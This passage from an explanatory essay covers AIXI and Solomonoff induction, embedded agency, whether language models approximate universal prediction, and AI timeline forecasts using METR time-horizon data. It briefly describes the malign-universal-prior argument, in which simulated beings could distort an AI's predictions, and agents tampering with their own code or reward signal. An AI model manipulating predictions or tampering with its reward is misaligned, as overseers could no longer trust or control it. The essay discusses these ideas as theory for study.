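Wyeth also changed his mind about Christiano's argument that the universal prior might be malign. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and in a few of these, intelligent beings might work out who relies on the universal prior and run simulations designed to distort its predictions. Wyeth first thought the argument weak, partly because nobody had proved it. He now finds it plausible, but regards it as a needlessly complicated example of a bad prior that discourages exploration.

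### The case for other foundations

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that separating the agent from its world hides several problems. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, so it can't hold a complete model of the world. Its parts may work against one another, and it may have to build a successor that it can trust.

An agent that reasons logically about its own code can get even a simple choice wrong. Suppose it can take $5 or $10, and it looks for a proof of what each choice would bring. If it takes the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true, because formal logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true. The agent may find a proof of this statement and take the $5 because of it, which makes the statement true. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* avoids this problem by requiring that every history have some probability,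 so the agent is never certain what it will do. However, the agent still needs sensible beliefs about actions it almost never takes.

Another problem is that Solomonoff induction assumes the reasoner already knows everything its hypotheses imply. A real agent has to guess the results of calculations it hasn't finished, including some about its own future decisions. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

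The method works like a betting market. A share might pay $1 if a particular distant digit of π is 7. If such shares kept selling for 20 cents and only a tenth of them paid out, a simple trading program could sell them and make unlimited profit. A logical inductor must set prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount. The price must then approach 10 cents, unless some efficient program can find a pattern in the digits. Unlike Solomonoff induction, the method is computable, though far too slow to use. Wyeth likes the idea but isn't convinced that how an agent handles unfinished calculations will much affect the behaviour of early superintelligent systems.

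In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) start from the limited size of embedded agents. They represent an agent as a pattern inside a larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life. In this game, each square of an endless grid is black or white, and its next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. The game can simulate any computer, so in principle it can simulate an agent of any finite size.

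The agent is always smaller than its world, however much memory it has. The colour of one square 100 steps from now can depend on a block of 201 by 201 squares, or 40,401 squares. An agent that occupies 10,000 squares couldn't record that block unless the block had a pattern the agent could compress. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that such agents should keep adapting instead of looking for a permanent solution. They propose a goal called interactivity, which in their experiments is how much continuing to learn improves prediction. Deep linear networks achieved higher interactivity as they grew, while the more common nonlinear networks struggled to sustain it.

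An agent that stops learning scores badly on this goal almost by definition, so the result gives little reason to think that every embedded agent must learn forever. They also partly defend AIXI's set-up by proving that if the surrounding world can affect the agent's internal state only through its inputs, the agent is equivalent to one that acts on a separate, partly hidden environment. AIXI's boundary between agent and environment is accurate in that case, but not when something like an anvil affects the internal state directly.

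### Which problems block a builder

Engineers can put two agents in a game without a grain of truth. Each agent can use an imperfect model of the other, as people do, and stop after a few rounds of "she thinks that I think". The engineers lose the guarantee that the agents will learn to predict each other, and reflective oracles restore it only for agents nobody can build. For engineers, this part of the dispute is therefore mainly about how good AIXI is as an ideal. The size of the world is a real obstacle, but mostly because it makes full search and complete models impossible, which is a problem for any design.

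Damage and tampering matter more in practice. Designers can protect a robot's computer with sensors, fixed rules and records of other robots' accidents, so the anvil problem doesn't rule out useful robots. But an agent that can reach its own memory, code or reward signal has options that AIXI's original formula leaves out, so forecasts based on it may miss them. Wyeth wants to find out whether direct approximations of AIXI can improve themselves at all. He would welcome a proof that they can't, since it might show how to build systems that are useful but less dangerous.

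## Whether large language models confirm the theory

Attempts to approximate AIXI have produced agents for small mazes, simple card games and grid puzzles. Large language models, which were not designed as approximations of AIXI, can translate, write software and prove theorems. Some proponents of universal AI still think these models support the theory. They argue that training a network to predict text turns it into a rough version of Solomonoff induction, and that this explains why it can do so much. Part of this argument has been proved, but the rest depends on which patterns networks learn easily and on the data used to train them.

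### How log loss produces a Bayesian mixture

A language model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its log loss on the tokens that actually come next. This procedure does not explicitly use hypotheses or Bayes' rule.

Suppose we train a network on coin tosses instead, using the three coins from the first section. We record 4,800 sequences of tosses, 1,600 from each coin. All 1,600 sequences from the double-headed coin begin with four heads, as do about 100 of those from the fair coin and none from the double-tailed one. In these 1,700 sequences, the fifth toss is heads 1,650 times, or 33 times in 34. If the network gives heads a probability of q after four heads, its average loss on the fifth toss is

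−(33/34) log₂ q − (1/34) log₂ (1 − q)

This is lowest, at 0.19 bits, when q is 33/34. An output of 1/2 would give a loss of 1 bit, and an output of 1 would give an infinite loss as soon as tails came up. The network therefore does best with an output of 33/34, the same probability that Bayes' rule gave. It only has to match the frequencies in its training data, because these reflect both the prior (each coin's share of the sequences) and the chance that each coin gives four heads.

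The general proof is just as short. Let w_ν be the share of training sequences that come from source ν. A training sequence then begins with x with probability ξ(x) = Σ w_ν · ν(x), which is a Bayesian mixture. The expected log loss of any predictor ρ is

L(ρ) = H(ξ) + D(ξ‖ρ)

H(ξ) is the entropy of the data, which is the lowest loss any predictor can achieve. D(ξ‖ρ), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the extra loss, in bits, from predicting with ρ instead of ξ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when ρ and ξ are the same. Training that reaches the lowest possible loss therefore produces the Bayesian mixture ξ, in which each source's prior weight is its share of the training data.

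The network's weights stay fixed after training, but its predictions still change as it reads a new sequence, moving towards those of the sources that fit the sequence so far. This would explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Researchers call this amortised inference, because the network is trained once and then gives Bayesian predictions without computing the posterior for each case. Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind, including Legg, set out this account in 2019.

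If the training sequences came from all computable sources, with each source ν supplying a share of about 2^(−K(ν)), the best predictor would be Solomonoff induction. But the theorem holds for any shares, and a network trained only on coin flips becomes a mixture over coins. Proponents therefore need separate evidence that language models cover a very wide range of sources and give more weight to the simple ones.

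### Compressing pictures with a text model

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) tested the range of language models by using them to compress images and speech. The method was arithmetic coding, which turns any predictor into a compressor by repeatedly narrowing an interval between 0 and 1. In the paper's illustration, a model encodes the word "AIXI". It gives A a probability of 0.45, which narrows the interval to between 0 and 0.45, and then gives I a probability of 0.6, which narrows it to between 0.09 and 0.36. After all four letters, seven binary digits are enough to identify the remaining interval, and a decoder with the same model can retrace the steps. The length of the code is almost exactly the model's total log loss.

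The tests used one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, split into chunks of 2,048 bytes. The language models started each chunk with the same weights and no memory of earlier chunks, so they could learn about a particular picture only from the part of the patch they had already seen. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. The last column adds the size of the model, at two bytes per parameter, and its figure for Chinchilla is calculated this way.

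| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Images, with the model's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LZMA2, a general-purpose program | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 57.9 |
| PNG, an image format | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 58.5 |
| FLAC, an audio format | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 | 60.9 |
| Small transformer trained on Wikipedia (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 216.5 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,453.4 |
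| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) | | 43.4 | 16.4 | about 14,000 |

Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained mainly on text, compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. This is striking evidence of the model's range, although PNG and FLAC were fairly weak baselines here. LZMA2, a general-purpose compressor, slightly beat both formats when it could work on the whole file. People also had to convert the images into a form the model could use. *LUMI* (2026) points out that a language model takes in and predicts text tokens, so an image compressor built on one needs an extra layer that converts pixels into tokens and the model's output into exact probabilities for pixels.

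The small transformer shows that a model can predict text well and still fail to compress images and speech. It compressed Wikipedia better than LZMA2 did but more than doubled the size of the image and speech data. Chinchilla was much larger and was trained on far more varied text, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed to its better results.

If the compressed file has to include the model, Llama 2's 14 gigabytes of weights make it over 14 times as large as the original. Without the weights, Llama 2's output is smaller than LZMA2's by about 14 per cent of the original text's size, so Llama 2 would have to compress roughly 100 gigabytes of similar text to make up for its weights. Chinchilla would need about a terabyte of images.

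Counting the weights is in the spirit of Solomonoff's theory, which penalises complicated hypotheses for their length, but it is a harsh test of a model that will be used for many other things. A fairer test of the learning method is to let an untrained network learn as it compresses, as large transformers have done with the Hutter Prize file, so that there are no weights to count. Neural networks that learn in this way compress well even when nothing is left out of the count, and the leading systems in text compression contests use them. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, report that in September 2026 the best entry in the Large Text Compression Benchmark, which has looser computing limits than the Hutter Prize, reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 97 megabytes. The widely used program gzip needed about 323 megabytes. Both figures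 include the size of the program. The best entry's result, about 9.7 per cent of the original size, is close to the 8.9 per cent that Llama 2 achieved with its weights left out, although Llama 2 could use no more than 2,048 bytes of context.

### Training on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Veness, tried to teach neural networks the universal prior directly. They ran random programs on a universal machine and trained the networks on the output. Solomonoff's formula gives the probability of each output, so a network that learned these probabilities would have learned the universal prior.

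There are infinitely many programs, though, and some run forever or never stop printing, so the team limited program length, the number of steps and output length. The frequencies then match a computable version of the universal prior, which approaches the full one as the limits rise. Because most random programs print nothing interesting, the team also sampled programs from a distribution that produced 137 times as many interesting ones. They proved that this sampling still gives a universal prior, but for a different reference machine.

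They also proved that a network trained on such data converges to Solomonoff induction if it can represent the right predictor and training finds it. They call these assumptions unrealistic and the conclusion tautological, so the evidence comes mostly from the experiments.

In the most informative experiment, the networks learned to predict bits from sources where each bit's probability depends on a varying number of previous bits. Context tree weighting, the method inside MC-AIXI-CTW, calculates the exact Bayesian mixture for such sources, so the correct predictions are known. On 6,000 test sequences of 256 steps each, the largest transformer and the largest LSTM (an older kind of network with a running memory) matched context tree weighting. This is good evidence that ordinary training on log loss can produce Bayesian predictions in practice.

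Large transformers trained on random programs also transferred what they had learned to other kinds of task, and larger networks generally did better. Grau-Moya and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks had learned broadly useful patterns. The theory gives reason to expect such transfer, but the transfer can't show how close the networks came to Solomonoff induction, because nobody can calculate the ideal predictions for comparison.

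Genewein, Hutter and others developed the idea in "Algorithmic compression via pretrained neural networks" (*Entropy*, 2026). According to Li and Teng, the paper treats training on sequences in general as learning to compress them by approximating Bayesian prediction over the processes that might have generated them. It also identifies a gap in the argument, since the Bayesian account assumes perfect training and a network able to represent the ideal predictor.

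### Where a preference for simplicity could come from

Language models learn from human text and not from random programs, so a preference for simple hypotheses would have to come from the text or from the network. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Micah Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems share a lot of structure and that neural networks are biased towards that kind of structure. In their experiments, even language models with random, untrained weights tended to generate simple sequences. The no-free-lunch theorems give all possible worlds equal weight. Almost all possible strings are patternless, but patternless data are very rare in practice, so the theorems do little to limit machine learning on real problems.

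Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, connects simplicity to weight decay, a standard part of training that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. The proof concerns transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and store each weight with fixed precision. For such a network, the smallest total size of the weights that can compute a function f grows in proportion to

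K(f) / log₂ K(f)

A function that takes 1,000 bits to describe needs about 100 units of weight by this formula, and one that takes a million bits needs about 50,000. Keeping the weights small is therefore a little like keeping a program short. In the best case, training with the right amount of weight decay compresses the data about as well as the single most probable program under the universal prior.

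Real training is not guaranteed to reach that best case, and a single program is not a mixture over all programs. Musat's early investigations also suggest that the usual priors over weights do not lead to anything like the universal posterior. Most language models also do not repeat one layer without limit. An ordinary transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and can run arbitrary programs only if it writes down intermediate steps and reads them back.

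In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026), Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues estimated the complexity of the weights themselves in networks of up to a billion parameters. The estimate fell as networks learned and rose when they started to overfit, or fit accidental details of the training data. The method uses a table to look up the complexity of blocks of at most four by four bits, so it would miss a short rule that generated all the weights at once. The results are consistent with the view that learning is compression, but also with most other theories in which training replaces random weights with organised ones.

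### A proposed proof

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim to prove that training a language model approximates the universal prior and that its predictions approximate Solomonoff induction. They take a text x and compress it with a trained language model. A program that contains the model, the compressed code, a random seed and the number of decoding steps can restore x and continue it. Wan and Mei add up 2^(−ℓ) for all such programs, one for each seed. I will call their sum A(x), and Solomonoff's sum over every program that prints x, M(x). Since M(x) includes the programs in A(x), we have

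A(x) ≤ M(x)

Better training shortens the compressed code and so raises A(x). Wan and Mei conclude that A(x) approaches M(x).

The inequality is correct, but it would hold for almost any compressor. A gzip decompressor together with a gzip file also prints x, so it too gives a sum less than M(x). Wan and Mei would need to bound the gap between the two sums, and they don't. Everything they prove would still hold if A(x) only rose from a billionth of M(x) to two billionths.

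They also build the language model's weights, about 112 billion bits for Llama 2, into the reference machine, so the weights don't count toward the program length. The theorem therefore compares a language model with a Solomonoff predictor whose programming language already contains that model. Further training changes the weights, and with them the reference machine and M(x), so A(x) is approaching a quantity that itself changes during training.

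Another problem with the argument about predictions is that the probability of the next bit is a ratio of two sums, and two sums that are both too low can have any ratio. Suppose M gives 0.09 to the text followed by 0 and 0.01 to the text followed by 1, so the next bit has a 90 per cent probability of being 0. If A gives them 0.001 and 0.009, it satisfies the inequality in both cases but puts the probability of a 0 at only 10 per cent.

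Wan and Mei's formula also adds about two bits to the code for every token, whereas arithmetic coding adds only one or two bits for a whole text. After 1,000 tokens, A(x) is about 2^2000 times smaller than the probability the language model assigns to the text. M(x) never falls below a fixed fraction of that probability, because the language model is one of the computable predictors in the universal mixture, so the ratio of A(x) to M(x) approaches zero as the text gets longer. A more efficient code would fix this defect, but it would not supply the missing limit on the gap between A(x) and M(x).

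Wan and Mei also tested advice suggested by the theory, which is to put examples in the prompt that are hard for the model to predict. In 12 comparisons across four models and three text classification tasks, this always beat using the examples the model was most confident about, by 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points. They did not compare it with choosing examples at random. The advice may well be useful, but it doesn't depend on Solomonoff's theory, because researchers have used low confidence to select training examples since the 1990s.

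### Small average errors and large rare ones

Li and Teng address the gap that Genewein and colleagues identified. They show that if a trained predictor's total expected log loss is within η bits of the ideal mixture's, almost all of the mixture's guarantee still holds on average. If worlds occur as often in use as in training, the predictor's average squared error, summed over all steps, exceeds the mixture's by at most 0.69η.

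In an individual world the result can be much worse. For a world μ that had a share w of the training data, the total squared error can be as high as about

1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

The log₂(1/w) term also applies to the ideal mixture, while approximation adds the η/w term. Under the universal prior, 1/w is roughly 2^K for a world of complexity K, so the first term grows linearly with K and the second grows exponentially. The table ignores constants and sets η to 0.001.

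| Complexity of the world, in bits | Term for the ideal mixture | Extra term for the approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | about 1 |
| 20 | 20 | about 1,000 |
| 30 | 30 | about 1 million |
| 40 | 40 | about 1 billion |

Li and Teng prove that this exponential growth is unavoidable by constructing predictors that are bad in one rare situation. Suppose a world prints a particular patternless opening and then zeros forever, and that the ideal mixture gives the opening a probability of 2^(−30), or about one in a billion. We build a predictor that copies the ideal one except after this opening, where it treats the next N bits as coin tosses. Each of these N predictions adds at most one bit of loss, and only when the opening occurs, so the expected loss rises by at most N × 2^(−30). With an allowance of 0.001 bits, N can be more than a million.

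This defect would be almost invisible during training. But in the world that begins with this opening, the predictor treats the next million zeros as coin tosses. Each guess adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of about half a million. Li and Teng show that errors of this order are possible in infinitely many worlds, however small the allowance.

The theorem shows that a predictor with a low average loss can be this bad in a rare world, but not that trained networks are. A predictor also can't be this bad in every rare world at once, because the failures together would raise its average loss too much. But the average loss can't be used to identify the worlds in which it fails. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models can score highly on benchmarks and still fail at unusual tasks.

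The danger depends on how much more common a kind of task is in use than in training. Suppose somebody uses the model only for tasks that made up a thousandth of the training data. With η at 0.001, Li and Teng's bound on the average excess error is about 12. For tasks that made up a millionth, it is about 900. Developers can lower the bound by adding examples of the rare tasks, so the result gives some theoretical support to this common practice.

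Approximation also makes the choice of reference machine more important. In exact Solomonoff induction, a translator of c bits between two machines adds at most about c bits of loss, but the bound for an approximate predictor contains a term of 4^c × η. That term is about 1,000 for a translator of ten bits, and with a translator of a few thousand bits the bound is too large to be useful in practice.

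### Whether the theory deserves credit

Even if language models approximate Solomonoff induction, the theory may have had little to do with their success. Google researchers designed the transformer in 2017 for machine translation. The scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as models, data and computing power grow, came from fitting curves to experimental results. Training on log loss follows from ordinary statistics and Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948. Nobody had to derive any of this from AIXI, and a theory deserves less credit for explaining a success afterward than for guiding the work that led to it.

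Large language models are better evidence for the wider tradition of treating prediction as compression than for AIXI. Hurwitz and colleagues note that in 1999, nearly two decades before the first GPT model, the computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed next-character prediction as a test of AI. He argued that accurate prediction would require understanding the text, and that the task is equivalent to compression. Hutter based his prize on the same idea in 2006. Both men were right about the importance of predicting text. But Mahoney's proposal needed only Shannon's link between prediction and compression, without a universal prior or a planner, and it set researchers a goal without giving them a method for reaching it.

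Theory did guide the design of CompressARC, the small network that learns each grid puzzle from scratch. Its paper, *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), names the Hutter Prize as the original inspiration and describes the network as an attempt to approximate the best possible compressor. But CompressARC solves far fewer puzzles than the large language models do.

Another objection is that a language model's training data are not drawn from the universal prior. Legal boilerplate takes many bits to describe but fills millions of web pages, while the output of a ten-line program that nobody has run is simple but appears nowhere. Weighting text by how often people write it therefore gives a different distribution from weighting it by program length.

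*From AGI to ASI* answers this well with its rule for fair comparisons. The rule compares AIXI with an architecture and its training method, and compares a trained model only with an AIXI that has been given the same text. Given the text of the internet, AIXI would also assign high probability to boilerplate. On this view, the text is evidence and the prior is whatever bias the untrained network starts with. Work by Goldblum and by Musat suggests that this bias favours simplicity, though neither shows that it is close to 2^(−K).

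### From prediction to planning

A language model trained on records of chess games predicts what the players will do, including their blunders. AIXI would use its predictions of the opponent to choose winning moves. *From AGI to ASI* replies that prediction is one half of AIXI and that planning could be added to it. MC-AIXI-CTW combined a learned predictor with a planner in this way. Developers of language models have pursued a similar goal differently, by training the models further with rewards and letting them work through a problem before they answer.

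Adding a planner to a text predictor is harder than it sounds, because text mostly records what other people did. Suppose doctors give a drug only to the most seriously ill patients, and half of them die, compared with one in twenty of the patients who don't receive it. A good predictor will expect more deaths among people who receive the drug. A planner that mistook this for the drug's effect would withhold it, even if it saves lives. *From AGI to ASI* itself notes that watching others is not always enough to learn to make decisions.

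A planner also makes rare errors more dangerous, because it looks for the plan with the highest predicted reward. Suppose 1,000 plans are each worth 0.5, and the predictor values 999 of them correctly but puts the last at 0.9. Its average error is 0.0004, but the planner will choose the overvalued plan. Li and Teng's average-case guarantee assumes that situations occur about as often in use as in training, and an agent that seeks out unusual opportunities can break that assumption through its own choices.

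### What would count against the claim

The claim that language models approximate Solomonoff induction can be too weak to refute. Any predictor is some distance from the ideal, and any improvement in its log loss can be described as progress towards it. More specific versions can be tested.

If in-context learning is Bayesian, a model's forecast for a coin of unknown bias should depend on how many heads and tails it has seen, not on their order. Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes ran related tests in 2024 and found that the language models of the time violated this kind of requirement. A defender can reply that people often invent "random" sequences, so the order of the tosses might contain information for a model trained on human text. The result still counts against a simple version of the claim that in-context learning is Bayesian, although newer models may behave differently.

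Researchers could test a language model's preference for simplicity with rules whose programs are equally short, some resembling common text and others unlike anything people write. A Solomonoff predictor might need more examples to learn the unfamiliar rules, because their programs could be longer on its reference machine. But the invariance theorem limits this disadvantage to a fixed number of bits, however complicated the rules become. If the language model's disadvantage kept growing as the rules became more complicated, the model would be relying on its familiarity with the training data and would not be close to a universal predictor.

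The argument would also be weaker if better prediction stopped bringing wider abilities, or if abilities improved greatly without better prediction. Training with rewards already makes models better at mathematics and programming, although it does not aim to predict ordinary text more accurately. A defender of the theory can count this training as the planning half of AIXI, but then success at predicting text explains only part of what these systems can do.

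## What past failure says about present programmes

Nobody built a general AI between 1956 and 2012, and sceptics often infer that present programmes will probably fail too. The inference has some force, since people who have failed at something for decades rarely succeed the following year. Its strength depends on what counts as an attempt and why the attempts failed.

### Fifty-six failed years

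Laplace's rule, which did badly on the calendar, can turn this record into a probability. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts with every value of that chance equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). The period from 1956 to 2012 supplies 56 failures, so the chance for the following year was 1/58, or about 1.7 per cent. The chance of success at some point in the next k years is

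k / (n + k + 1)

Over twenty years, this comes to 20/77, or 26 per cent. So even if the failures were the only evidence, they would not make general AI a remote prospect.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) begins with a similar calculation and then explains why it is too optimistic. Before any failures, the rule gives a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year of research and a 91 per cent chance in the first ten. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have started much lower. The result also depends on how time is divided into trials. If a trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99 per cent.

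Davidson therefore lets the user choose the chance of success in the first year, 1/N. In the version he mostly uses, the yearly chance falls to 1/(N + n) after n years without success, and the chance of success within the next k years is k/(N + n + k − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2.

The user also has to choose when to start counting. Davidson considers 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, and 1945, the date of the first digital computer. He also tries 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, and 1650, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. The table applies his formula to the twenty years after 2012.

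| Start of the count | Failed years by 2012 | First-year chance 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 12 | 61% | 15% | 6.0% | 1.9% |
| 1956 | 56 | 26% | 11% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| 1945 | 67 | 23% | 11% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| 1650 | 362 | 5.2% | 4.2% | 2.9% | 1.4% |

The start date matters a great deal under Laplace's rule but much less with a first-year chance of 1/300, Davidson's central choice. Someone who begins with 1/300 has already allowed for a long wait, so 56 failures only reduce the yearly chance to 1/356. A sceptic who thinks general AI very unlikely in the next few decades must therefore base most of that confidence on something other than the failures, such as a belief from the start that the problem would take centuries.

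Davidson bases his range on several comparisons, all of which he considers weak. He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields have reached, with a median time of 75 years, and tries to adjust for the failures the list omits. Mathematicians have solved notable open conjectures at a rate of about 1/170 per year. Technologies that transform work and society have been rare, which suggests a yearly chance below 1/130.

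The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. With his central values, Davidson gets a 4 per cent chance of general AI by 2036 if he counts years, 8 per cent if he counts researchers' labour, and 15 per cent if he counts increases in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. The last two figures are higher because he expected labour and computing power to grow quickly, which puts more trials in the years ahead. His overall estimate was 8 per cent, and he found anything from 1 to 18 per cent plausible. He counts a system as general AI only if it can match any human at virtually every cognitive task and costs no more than a person.

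A comment on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong post about the framework, objects that research has no clear "first trial" whose probability could determine the probabilities of all later trials. Davidson had argued that the trials need not be literal, because they are a way to spread probability over the total effort required.

A more serious problem, as Davidson acknowledges, is that the method ignores evidence of how close existing systems are to the goal. If the years to 2026 count as 14 more failures, Laplace's rule gives a 1.4 per cent chance of success in the next year and a 22 per cent chance in the next twenty. Both figures are lower than in 2012, although machines have since learned to translate, write software and prove theorems.

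### Whether the failures belong together

Laplace's rule also assumes that the trials are alike. Suppose a sceptic counts 70 failed projects, in which ten teams tried each of seven methods. The rule gives the next project a 1/72 chance of success if the sceptic counts projects, but it gives the next new method a 1/9 chance if the sceptic counts methods. Counting methods is better if teams that share a method tend to fail for the same reason, as the many teams that wrote rules by hand apparently did.

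The choice of reference class matters even more for AIXI. Hardly any of the projects before 2012 used Bayesian methods, and nobody had tried AIXI's methods on a large scale. A class limited to designs like AIXI contains only a few small experiments, too few to support a forecast of failure.

Sceptics can make a better argument from past failure by considering only designs that researchers derived from a general theory of intelligence and then tried to scale up. The General Problem Solver, Soar and OpenCog were all such designs, and none reached its goal. AIXI seems to belong to the same class. Hutter can still reply that most of the earlier theories neglected induction, so the argument depends on why those designs failed.

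### Explanations that lead to different forecasts

If the failures came from wrong ideas, as Deutsch believes, the length of the record is nearly worthless for forecasting. The missing idea might come next year or never. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) distinguish progress by "grind", which takes money and hard work, from progress by insight. People can often estimate how long grind will take, but insight is much harder to predict. Mathematicians rarely guess when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, even though they know exactly what they have to prove.

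The roboticist Hans Moravec blamed a shortage of computing power. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated how much a machine would need, starting with the retina. The retina performs about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions for each, so matching it takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 100 trillion instructions per second.

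*Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) describes a "long stall" from 1960 to 1990, when the typical AI program ran at about a million instructions per second. Computers got cheaper, but the money available for each one fell just as fast, from $10 million in the mid-1960s to $10,000 in the late 1980s. On these figures, the programs had a hundred-millionth of the power they needed. Thirty years of failure at that level would be very weak evidence about what happens with enough power.

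Moravec expected cheap machines to reach the required power in the 2020s, but his estimate of that requirement rose over time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he put it at one trillion operations per second in the 1970s and ten trillion in the 1980s, before he settled on 100 trillion. In 1974 he had thought that an Apollo-scale effort could build the machine in about ten years. His price forecast was more accurate, as Grace (2015) found that computing power cost about three times what his 1997 graph implied, a small error for an 18-year extrapolation.

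More computing power did not make every method succeed, as Japan's Fifth Generation project showed. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, offers a reason in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge into their programs, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and a simpler method does better by applying search or learning on faster machines. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The pattern fits those four fields well, but Sutton chose them after the winning methods were known, and they don't establish that search and learning are enough for everything a person can do.

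Sutton's lesson is awkward for both sides of the dispute about AIXI. AIXI consists almost entirely of search and learning, so it fits the spirit of his advice. But he wants methods that improve as computing power grows, and brute-force approximations of AIXI improve very little. The Bayesian designs that learn fastest rely on assumptions about objects, pen strokes or symmetries, and Sutton thinks researchers should stop building in such assumptions.

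Some of the failure may also come from changing definitions of intelligence. Many people regarded chess as a test of intelligence until Deep Blue beat the world champion, and then decided that it wasn't one. They had a good reason, since Deep Blue could only play chess. But if people raise the standard after every success, the record of failure will continue whatever machines can do, so it can't support a forecast. Avoiding this requires a test that sceptics and supporters both accept before a machine passes it.

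### How well people have forecast AI

Armstrong and Sotala also examined a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers had compiled. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance. He also separated experts in relevant fields from journalists, writers and amateurs.

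The experts disagreed widely, often by fifty years. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of their 62 predictions (34 per cent) and in 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39 per cent). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Only 12 of 55 predictions in the study fell within five years of the forecaster's expected date of death, which does not support the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

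The sample has only 15 failed predictions, and one person turned vague phrases such as "within thirty years" into dates. The results are still a good reason to distrust anyone's exact date. They don't show that general AI is far away, since a poor forecast can be too late as well as too early. It can also be reasonable to keep saying "twenty years". If the chance of success were a constant 3.4 per cent per year, the median wait would have been twenty years in both 1960 and 2010.

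A later study by Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh examined five famous predictions, including the Dartmouth proposal. They found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement.

### What has changed since 2012

According to *From AGI to ASI*, the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, or about a millionfold. During the stall Moravec described, the power available to a typical AI program hardly changed for thirty years. If earlier programmes failed for lack of computing power, present ones are being tried under different conditions. Better algorithms have also helped, though more through many small improvements than through breakthroughs like the transformer, so recent progress has depended more on what Armstrong and Sotala call "grind" than on "insight".

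METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that relates this time to the model's chance of success. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A horizon of five hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert five hours, however long the model takes.

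METR published new results on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year.

These numbers are hard to measure precisely. Before the November update, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few long tasks. Its estimates also depend on which tasks it includes. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing software in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are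 getting harder to measure.

The models did worse on tasks where a program cannot check the answer. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily train a model with rewards when a program can check its work, as in mathematics and coding, but this is much harder for tasks like choosing a research direction.

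Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmarks exaggerate what models can do at work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google showing that the real tasks models can complete are much shorter than the benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

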